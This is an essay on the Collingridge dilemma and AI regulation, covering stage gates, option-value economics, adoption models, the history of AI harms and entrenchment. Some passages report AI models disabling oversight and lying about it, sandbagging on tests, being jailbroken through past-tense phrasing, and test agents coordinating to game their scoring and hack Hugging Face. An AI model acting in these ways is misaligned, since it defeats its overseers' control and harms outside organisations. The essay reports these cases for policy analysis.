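The research councils made the test conditional on a *stage gate*, a checkpoint that a project has to pass before it can continue. An independent panel assessed the team's answers to five criteria and advised the councils whether the test should go ahead and on what conditions (Fondazione Bassetti, 2013). Two of the criteria covered safety and regulatory compliance. The other three required the team to explain the test's purpose clearly, think about future applications and their effects, and plan how to find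 out what the public and other interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety and regulations but wanted more work on the other three. The councils postponed the test that September, while campaign groups were calling for it to be cancelled. In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the volcanologist who led the project, called the test off. His two main reasons were that there were no agreed rules for such experiments, and that people involved in the project had applied for a patent on similar technology before it began, which created a possible conflict of interest. The rest of the research continued.

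The gate made a difference, because without it the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011. But the panel never recommended abandoning the test, the patent might have caused trouble anyway, and the campaigners may also have influenced the decision. So it's hard to say how much of the outcome was due to the method.

Canceling the test cost society little knowledge, because the test would have taught engineers about hoses and balloons and nothing about the climate. The loss could be serious with a more informative experiment. If a society stops research on a technology because it knows too little about it, it will still lack that knowledge if it needs the technology later.

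### Do these methods change what gets built?

Some evidence suggests that early public discussion affects research funding. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering called for a debate on nanotechnology before opinions hardened, and campaign groups, research councils and the government organized a series of public dialogues between 2005 and 2008. Jones writes in Soft Machines that these dialogues influenced funding decisions and led to some better ones, and that the debate was much less bitter than the one about genetically modified crops. He was involved in this work, so his account is well informed but not independent. The debate may also have been calmer because nanotechnology gave the public fewer obvious products to object to.

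Policies have changed too. The University of Exeter's *Responsible innovation* credits Richard Owen, a professor there, with significant changes at two British funding bodies and the European Commission, starting with a 2009 call for research on carbon capture. The university has good reason to emphasize its own professor's influence. Even if the claim is right, it shows only that funders adopted new procedures, not that scientists then produced different technologies.

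The main account of the SPICE gate has a similar limitation, because its authors worked alongside the project and helped to design the gate. None of this evidence compares projects that used these methods with similar projects that didn't. Funders could run this comparison fairly easily, for example by choosing at random which of a hundred risky proposals must pass a stage gate, then comparing how the two groups' designs had changed after five years.

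The successes so far come mostly from publicly funded research, where control was already fairly easy. The councils could delay the SPICE balloon because they were paying for it, just as public funders could set rules for recombinant DNA research. Companies that pay for their own research don't face that pressure. Ribeiro and colleagues report that universities, public bodies and consultancies lead most projects on responsible innovation, and that many businesses barely know what the term means. Some businesses do similar things under other names, such as corporate sustainability, but they tend to prefer codes of conduct and community events, neither of which requires giving an outside panel the power to delay a product.

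## When is it worth acting before harms are known?

A society that acts early may restrict a harmless technology, but if it waits, it may face a harm that has become hard to correct. People could compare these risks if they could put rough numbers on both. The invented example below shows what the decision would depend on.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 30% chance of causing a harm that would cost society £100m if nobody corrected it. Restricting the technology now would prevent the harm but cost £10m in lost benefits. If society waits and the harm appears, it can still remove the harm by paying a control cost.

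If the control cost is £20m, waiting costs £6m on average (30% of £20m), so it's better to wait. If entrenchment raises the control cost to £60m, waiting costs £18m on average, so it's better to restrict the technology now. The two options cost the same when the control cost is about £33m, which is the £10m cost of restricting now divided by the 0.3 chance of harm. The £100m doesn't affect this comparison, because society always corrects the harm in the end.

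It does matter if opponents can block the correction. Suppose the correction costs only £20m, but companies that profit from the technology block it half the time. If the harm appears, society can expect to pay £10m for correction (half of £20m) and suffer £50m of damage (half of £100m). Waiting then costs 30% of £60m, which is £18m again. Even a one-in-six chance of blockage would be enough to make early restriction the better choice, because a blocked correction costs society five times as much as a successful one.

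Correction can also fail because the harm has spread too far. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give the example of pandemics in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Closing a border works best before the infection has crossed it, which is also when officials know least about the disease. They suggest that the case for strong intervention in AI could likewise weaken over time, even as the evidence improves.

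A third choice is to keep the technology easy to correct. Suppose society can do this for £2m, perhaps by maintaining a working alternative and writing a right of withdrawal into the first licenses. This keeps the cost of control at £20m and prevents blockage, so the total is £8m (£2m plus £6m).

| What happens if society simply waits | Wait | Restrict now | Pay for flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
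| Correction costs £20m and nobody blocks it | **£6m** | £10m | £8m |
| Correction costs £60m | £18m | £10m | **£8m** |
| Correction costs £20m but fails half the time | £18m | £10m | **£8m** |

The third choice, Collingridge's remedy, spends money to make a mistake cheaper to fix, without changing the chance of harm. In the last two rows it is worth paying up to £4m for this, above which restriction costs less. In the first row it wastes £2m, because the technology would have stayed easy to correct anyway.

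Croy objected that deciding how much flexibility to buy requires some ability to predict. In this example, a rough prediction is enough. If the technology will become entrenched, as in the last two rows, paying £2m for flexibility is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of harm is between 5% and 40%, so two experts who put the chance at 10% and 35% could agree on what to do. They would still need to know that £2m is enough to buy the flexibility, which is hard to check before anyone has tried to use it.

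### The value of keeping a choice open

A society can also delay the technology itself until it knows more. Two economics papers on decisions about land, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), independently described the value of this kind of delay. It is now called *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while waiting to learn more. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

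In an example with invented numbers, a road through a forest would bring £4m of benefits over the next decade. After that, there is a 60% chance that the road will be worth £20m more than the forest, and a 40% chance that it will be worth £20m less. On average, the road is worth £4m more than the forest in that later period. A planner who considers only averages expects £8m from building now and £4m from building in ten years, and so builds now.

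But a planner who waits will know which case is true before deciding. She builds the road if it is worth more than the forest, gaining £20m, and otherwise leaves the forest alone and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 60% of £20m, or £12m, which is more than the £8m from building now. The option value is £8m, the difference between this £12m and the £4m the first planner expected from waiting.

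Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. An irreversible step can still be right. If the road brought more than £8m in its first decade, the planner should build it at once. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, repeated this point to a critic who had confused option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which is often negative.

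Option value also depends on learning something during the delay, because postponing a decision gains nothing if no information arrives. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that option value is formally the same as the value of being able to postpone an investment. The ability to postpone works like a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price.

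### Rules can be irreversible too

Both new technologies and the rules that restrict them can commit society to something it can't undo, so option value can favor either acting early or waiting. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, weighed two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. A reason to wait is that a rule may force power companies to buy expensive filters, and they can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be mild.

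Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains the difference by asking which kind of news would make people regret their earlier decision. Suppose a pollutant stays in the air for a century. If it proves less harmful than expected, the government can relax the limits, but if it proves worse, nobody can remove what is already there. The possibility of bad news should therefore make the limits stricter. Now suppose the pollutant disappears within a week but the filters used to control it last forty years. If the pollutant proves less harmful than expected, people will be stuck with filters they didn't need, and that possibility should make the limits looser.

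Lost benefits can be permanent as well. In Pindyck's example, a government protects a wilderness by forbidding a ski resort. It can allow the resort later, but it can't recover the wages and holidays that people missed in the meantime. With a delayed medicine, the loss would include patients who died before it was approved.

In Pindyck's 1998 model, a rule's irreversibility can have a large effect on when to adopt it. A government can permanently end emissions of a pollutant at a cost it can't recover, while the damage from each ton drifts unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors adopting the rule once the damage is high enough that the rule's benefits equal its costs. With a 4% discount rate, no expected trend in the damage and yearly swings of about 20%, the government should wait under Pindyck's formula until the damage is twice that level, because adopting the rule commits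 society to all of its future costs, while waiting another year adds only one more year of emissions.

That reasoning assumes that another year of waiting can't do much harm. Pindyck's 2006 survey describes how the possibility of catastrophe changes the answer. In a model by Clarke and Reed, a catastrophe may happen at any time and permanently destroy all welfare. If its likelihood doesn't depend on pollution, people should pollute more, because restraint would not protect them. If its likelihood rises steeply as pollution accumulates, they should pollute less. Pindyck found no general rule for which irreversibility outweighs the other.

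The case for acting early on a new technology depends partly on whether wider use makes a disaster more likely or harder to escape, and partly on how much of a rule's cost people could recover by repealing it. A government has much less reason to wait before imposing a temporary limit that requires no special equipment than before imposing a permanent one that forces companies to rebuild their factories.

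### Two models of AI adoption

Whether to delay a technology also depends on where knowledge about it comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, which strengthens the case for some drilling. But biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Two recent economic models of AI lead to different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

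In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about a technology's harms as time passes, however many people use it. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have harmful uses that will one day cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

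Their illustration uses these numbers:

- The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%.
- The initial chance that the new technology will cause a disaster is 20%. If there is going to be one, it takes 20 years to arrive on average.
- After a disaster, half of the sectors using the new technology are stuck with it, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output.

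With these numbers, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one will ever happen falls from 20% to about 8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement can lead to more harm. Second, more of the technology's benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, however, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

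The long delay also depends on the model's assumption that the two technologies start out equally productive, so society loses little by ignoring the new one at first. In the 2.6% case, the model's equations imply that no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years, by which time it is only 11% more productive than the old one. Society would lose more by postponing a technology that was much more useful from the start.

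In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can slow them down, but a single tax for all sectors can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. That order may be wrong, since a use can be profitable for a company and very harmful to everyone else. In the model, a government can do better than leaving companies alone by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

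Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, also treats the harm as uncertain but assumes that people discover it by using AI. The model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second. If everyone uses it in the first period, they are certain to notice.

The table applies Gans's model to invented numbers. Full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful AI does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The last column replaces learning by use with what Gans calls "lab learning", which is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. In that column, the laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a harm if one exists.

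| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*Best level of AI use in the first period. The figures come from the payoffs in Gans's model, because two formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain algebra errors. The errors don't change the overall pattern.*

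If people can stop using AI, it's worth trying even when the odds look bad. At a 35% chance of harm, using AI in the first period loses 0.4 on average. But people then know whether it is safe, and the 65% chance of using it safely in the second period is worth about 0.59 today. If they can't stop, the prospect of learning makes optimists more careful and can make mild pessimists more willing to try AI. If people can learn from lab tests but can't stop using AI once they start, everyone in the table should wait for the tests.

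Gans allows that testing sometimes teaches as much as use. Drugs and building materials behave much the same inside a laboratory as outside it, so it makes sense to test them first. But laboratory tests are worse at showing how people will adapt to a technology. Generative AI in schools might make students harder to assess and so discourage them, while over a longer period also giving them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial could detect the first effect and miss the second.

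The weakest assumption in Gans's model is that wide use reliably reveals harm, since the wide use of leaded gasoline helped to hide the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has the opposite weakness because it assumes that knowledge simply arrives with time. A patient society could then escape the information problem by waiting, but Collingridge argued that many harms don't appear until a technology is widely used. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn, and suggest that future work examine trying the technology in a few sectors.

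The amount of use needed to reveal the dangers therefore matters as much as whether use is needed at all. An oil company can learn a lot from a few exploratory wells. If a small trial of AI in one hospital would reveal most of the dangers, society could learn about them without becoming dependent on AI. But a small trial will miss dangers that come from millions of people using AI at once.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They study a regulator who limits how fast a company may scale up a technology and adjusts the limit over time. They prove that this approach gives the best worst-case guarantee, however people learn about the dangers. That is useful to a regulator who doesn't know whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are closer to the truth. But it may perform much worse than the best rule for the regulator's actual situation.

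*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) deals with a different unknown, which is how much safety a given amount of research will produce. Because of this uncertainty, a government that regulates pace by fixing the acceptable level of risk can't be sure when the technology will be ready, and one that fixes the date can't be sure how much risk will remain.

### Is it better to start sooner or move faster?

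A government that has decided to regulate could start earlier or roll out its rules faster. Kim (2026), an independent researcher, compares the two in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, using a simulation called SIAM. In the simulation, starting a year earlier reduces the "social burden" of unregulated AI by 64.2%, while completing the rollout in one year instead of two reduces it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that governments facing the Collingridge dilemma should begin with guidelines or other soft rules instead of waiting for a perfect law.

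The simulation has two S-shaped curves, one for the spread of AI and one for the share of AI that rules cover, and the burden is the area between them. Kim bases the second curve on the European Union's AI Act, which came into force 1.67 years after the launch of ChatGPT and was due to apply generally two years after that. Regulation reaches its halfway point at the starting date plus half the rollout time, or 2.67 years after the launch. AI reaches its halfway point after one year.

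The result follows almost entirely from this setup. The area between two such curves is roughly the distance between their halfway points, which is 1.67 years. Starting a year earlier shortens that distance by a year, or 60%. Cutting a year from the rollout shortens the distance by half a year, or 30%, because only half of the rollout comes before the halfway point. Simple division gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. Kim acknowledges that the model rests on theoretical assumptions and that its figures illustrate a tendency rather than predict real costs.

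The simulation also leaves out the information problem. Every rule reduces the burden, whether or not it addresses a real harm, and a mistaken rule has no downside. This is like setting the cost of early restriction in the worked example at zero instead of £10m, which would always make it better to act early. SIAM can't show whether a government should act before it understands a technology, but it does suggest that a quick rollout may not make up for a late start.

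### Where would the numbers come from?

All of these models except SIAM need a probability of harm, and Collingridge denied that anyone choosing a new technology has one. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, then doubled it to 20% to allow for lesser harms. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about such values. Pindyck found in 2006 that people knew very little about the likelihood of a climate catastrophe either, although economists had studied global warming more than most environmental problems.

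The size of the harm is no easier to estimate. If people know the possible outcomes but not their odds, they can try a range of probabilities and see whether the best choice changes, as with the two experts who disagreed about the worked example. They can't do this for a harm that nobody has thought of. A chemist in 1930 could have tried every probability that CFCs were poisonous or flammable and still not have thought of the ozone layer.

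People can use Collingridge's tests to estimate the cost of control in advance if the remedy is to abandon the technology. But a much smaller remedy may be enough, and its cost depends on which harm appears. Smog was much cheaper to deal with than people's dependence on cars, so a planner in 1908 could not have given a single cost of controlling the car, even with a perfect forecast of how many people would own one.

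## Could AI's harms be known early enough to act on?

People warned about most of AI's known harms years before those harms became common, and some of the warnings are older than the technology. A few were specific enough to act on, but others were too vague to guide lawmakers. Some effects are also so rare that nobody could have measured them until millions of people were using AI. The information problem is therefore much worse for some of AI's harms than for others.

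### When people learned of each harm

| Harm | Early serious warning | First solid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1988 | 2018, in commercial software |
| Fraud using cloned voices and faces | 2018 | 2024 |
| Copying of protected work | 2017 | 2020 |
| Emotional harm from chatbots | 1976 | 2025, and still mixed |
| Loss of human control | 1951 | Laboratory evidence from 2024, which experts interpret differently |

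The exact dates depend on what counts as "serious" and "solid", but the order of events is fairly clear.

The warning about bias came from a real case in 1988, when Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a London medical school had been screening applicants with a program that marked down women and people with non-European names. The program imitated the school's past decisions, and modern AI systems also learn from past data. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found the same kind of problem in three companies' software for telling men from women in photographs. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. As with leaded gasoline, ignorance was not the main obstacle, because the companies could have run this check before selling the software and had thirty years' notice that it was needed.

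Fraud using AI came sooner after it was predicted. In 2018 a group of 26 researchers predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that criminals would use AI to imitate people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research written for governments, finds that such crimes are well documented but that there is little systematic data on how common they are. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) concludes that governments should not dismiss a harm because the data are limited, or claim to know more than they do.

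The facts about AI and copyright were available before most people had used the technology. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel warned in 2017 that training AI on protected works might not count as fair use. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. ChatGPT appeared two years later. The dispute since then has largely been over whether AI companies owe anyone money, and knowing more about AI's effects would not settle that.

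Chatbots' effects on mental health are much closer to the problem Collingridge described. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, warned in 1976 that even brief use of it could produce delusional thinking in normal people, but nobody could tell how often this would happen. Companion chatbots, designed for emotional conversation, now have tens of millions of users, and studies disagree about whether they make people more or less lonely. Bengio and colleagues cite company data suggesting that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania.

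A small trial would probably have missed this. If 0.07% of users show such signs, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 50% chance of including none of them. A larger trial might still not show whether the chatbot caused the illness, because some people would have become ill anyway. To detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, researchers would need roughly 150,000 people who use the chatbot and 150,000 who don't. Once most people use chatbots, people who don't become hard to find, as people unexposed to leaded gasoline did.

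Other effects of using AI show up in small groups. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, three months after doctors started using AI, they were worse at finding tumors without it. A trial in a few hospitals could reveal such an effect before other hospitals adopted the technology.

Of AI's possible harms, loss of control has the oldest warning and the most disputed evidence. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. A review by Bengio and colleagues defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Nothing like that has happened, but in laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then given false accounts of what they did. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the review, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*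 (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

The table is somewhat unfair to Collingridge, because it's easy to pick out the correct warnings afterward. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. A government that had acted on every such warning would have restricted some fairly harmless systems. Turing's warning had a different weakness, since nobody in 1951 could have turned it into a useful rule.

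### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but people may be hurt while governments wait for conclusive evidence.

The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma but differs in what goes wrong after a delay. Collingridge worried that the technology would become hard to change. The evidence dilemma would exist even if governments could change AI instantly and for free, because people could still be harmed before the evidence came in. When Bengio and colleagues write about entrenchment, they mean the danger of "entrenching ineffective interventions", which is closer to Pindyck's irreversible regulations than to Collingridge's irreversible technologies.

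Bengio and colleagues also explain the missing evidence differently from Collingridge, who emphasized effects that nobody could foresee. They agree that science has large gaps, but they add that AI companies know a lot that outsiders don't, such as what data they used and what went wrong in internal tests. Disclosure would fix that part of the problem without any improvement in forecasting.

Finally, Collingridge gave up on better predictions and looked for technologies that people could easily correct, whereas Bengio and colleagues try to give policymakers better evidence and make no policy recommendations. The two approaches are compatible, since a society has to notice a mistake before it can correct it. But evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition of their report appeared in February and covers research published before December 2025.

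The review also leaves out bias and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to focus on newer risks where uncertainty is greatest. So the evidence dilemma, in the review's sense, is mainly about the most capable systems and doesn't describe every harm from AI.

A United Nations scientific panel came closer to Collingridge's version of the dilemma in its first report, in July 2026. According to beSpacific, the panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but may get clear evidence only when it is too late to act on it.

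### Why AI is hard to judge in advance

A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all. The same model may write a school essay, advise a patient and look for flaws in a bank's software, so the question of whether "AI" is safe is probably too broad to have a single answer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* classes AI as a weakly defined technology because its uses vary so much.

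New abilities can also appear between one version and the next. As developers train larger models on more data, the models' average error in predicting text falls fairly regularly, but Kolt and colleagues point out that no one can tell from this which tasks a model will be able to do. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to remain too hard for AI for several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems, and OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%.

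Some of the sudden jumps in AI ability come from the way people measure it. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 11% to 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. Testers who had measured the individual steps would have foreseen the improvement. But they would have had to know which task to watch, which is hard with a technology that can do so many things.

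Even a well-understood model may behave differently with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard tests.

The speed of adoption makes all of this worse. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did. Ethicists are trying to judge a technology that is still changing, and people may come to depend on it before the ethicists finish.

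### What tests and small incidents can reveal

AI does have one large advantage over the car. An AI company can run a finished model through thousands of tasks in a few days, before any customer has used it. A carmaker in 1908 had no way to observe the effects of a million cars over twenty years before selling the first one.

These tests have already affected what companies release. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though nobody had shown that a model had caused such harm. This resembles the rule that Touart proposed for leaded gasoline in 1925, under which the maker has to show that a product is safe. But the companies acted voluntarily and judged the results themselves.

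Tests of AI models are becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use. In some experiments, models did worse on tests of dangerous abilities when they were told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers have also got around some safeguards simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

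A test also has to target a particular harm. AI companies test whether their models can help people make biological weapons because people had already thought of that danger. The companies could miss an unfamiliar harm, just as the makers of CFCs missed the damage to the ozone layer.

Small failures are another source of early evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Airlines use minor failures to learn about rare crashes, and AI companies could do the same if large failures have similar causes to small ones. Grey and Segerie warn against relying on this approach alone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure that destroyed humanity.

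### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had meant to isolate them from one another and from outside systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages. Within days, about 1,200 agents were using this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

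METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had access to more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but relied heavily on AI tools to read them because there was so much material. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the published account. METR's main findings are probably sound, but it did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

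Several warnings preceded the attack. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that models were finding loopholes in their tests. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. On July 1, ten days before the attack began, the UN panel published its report, which said there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026)).

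The experts were right about the type of problem but underestimated how soon agents could work together on this scale. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods and lost track of longer tasks. Five months later, hundreds of agents sustained a joint project for several days. This shows how quickly a careful assessment can become outdated, although the incident was still far from loss of control as the review defines it, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

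OpenAI also failed to notice evidence it already had. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) add in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that the company detected this only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. KQED reports that Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. So for about two months, the problem was mainly that nobody had spotted the danger in the records, rather than that it was unknowable.

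The incident got much more attention than the earlier warnings. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a turning point. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an open letter that summer calling for controls on the pace of AI development. Torreggiani and colleagues list several similar cases that became public afterward. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations during security tests, and Australia revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

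The law has changed much less. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation. California sued OpenAI in November, but by early December Congress had not passed a law to regulate frontier AI. Five months is a short time for legislation, so the incident may still lead to such a law. But public alarm can fade before it produces lasting rules. The deaths at Bayway in 1924 helped stop sales of leaded gasoline within months, but sales resumed in 1926.

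### New abilities in a technology already in wide use

Collingridge described a technology that is first new and poorly understood, then established and hard to change, but AI is in both stages at once. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and a small number of models support products in medicine, finance and education. Yet developers keep adding abilities whose effects nobody has had time to study.

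The information problem returns with each new ability, because people have to learn what harm it can do. Companies have had years to learn how chatbots can mislead people, but they can infer little from that experience about what hundreds of cooperating agents will do. The power problem doesn't necessarily ease, because a new ability can reach people through products they already depend on. K, the date when people know enough to act, therefore moves later for each new ability, while E, the date when change becomes difficult, may already have passed for the product that contains it.

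A company can still hold back a new ability or remove it from a model that runs on the company's own computers, and this is usually easy if customers haven't yet built anything around it. Each ability therefore has its own short period before it becomes entrenched, which starts before the public has access to it.

During that period, outsiders depend on the developer to tell them what it has found. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. A model kept inside the company can still harm others. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

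## How hard has AI become to change?

In late 2026, companies can still change an AI model quickly and fairly cheaply, but it would be slow and expensive for a society to greatly reduce its use of AI. Nobody can recall an *open-weight model*, because its developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to copy. The power problem is much worse for some parts of AI than for others, and different people control each part.

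| Part of AI | Who could change it | How fast | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on the developer's own computers | The developer | Hours to months | Retraining and testing |
| Products, and the people who rely on them | Businesses and users | Weeks for software, years for skills | Lost skills and habits |
| Data centers and their power supply | Investors, utilities and governments | Years | Money already spent |
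| Companies' political influence | Voters, legislators and courts | Months to years | Organized opposition |
| Rivalry between countries | Governments acting together | Years, if at all | Fear of falling behind |
| Open-weight copies | Nobody | Never | Nobody can find every copy |

*The speeds are rough estimates.*

### Models and the products built on them

Developers replace their leading models within months, and sometimes change the whole approach behind them. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes the trouble this caused for the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters first wrote rules for particular uses of AI, then had to add rules for general-purpose models. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer on each answer, so the computing power used in training became a poor guide to a model's abilities. The drafters struggled because the technology kept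 changing, which is nearly the opposite of entrenchment.

Developers can also make a model safer, up to a point. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking.

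If a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can replace it for every customer at once, which no carmaker could do with a dangerous car. But customers may still resist. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and complained, so OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it until February 2026, a delay of six months.

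Businesses that build products on AI can usually switch to another company's model with a small change to their code, though a hospital or bank would have to test the new model first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models among the best, so the market hasn't locked in a single supplier in Arthur's sense.

It would be much harder for these businesses to stop using AI altogether. More than a billion people now use it, and some are losing the skills needed to work without it, like the doctors who became worse at finding tumors. Typists kept QWERTY because they already knew it, whereas people may come to depend on AI because they have stopped learning how to work without it. A company that stops hiring junior programmers for five years can cancel its AI subscription in a day, but it will take years to train the experienced programmers it needs to replace the AI.

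### Data centers and electricity

Most of the money is in data centers. In November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93% of it came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly what Japan uses in a year. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities.

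A tax that would have stopped a company from building a data center may be too small to make it close one, because the company has already spent the money. The effect is weaker for chips, which become outdated within several years, than for buildings, grid connections and new power stations, which last for decades.

These investments commit society to having a lot of computing power, but not to any particular use of it. Leicht points out that the best chips are good at almost everything, so nobody can tell from a cluster what its owner will run on it tomorrow. That makes forecasting harder but correction cheaper. If a government orders a developer to replace a dangerous model with a safer one, the data center is still worth about as much as before. Catalytic converters similarly reduced smog without anyone having to rebuild the roads.

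Much of the entrenchment has also yet to happen. The IEA expects data centers to use slightly more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA doesn't expect all of them to go ahead. Canceling a planned project wastes much less money than closing a finished one.

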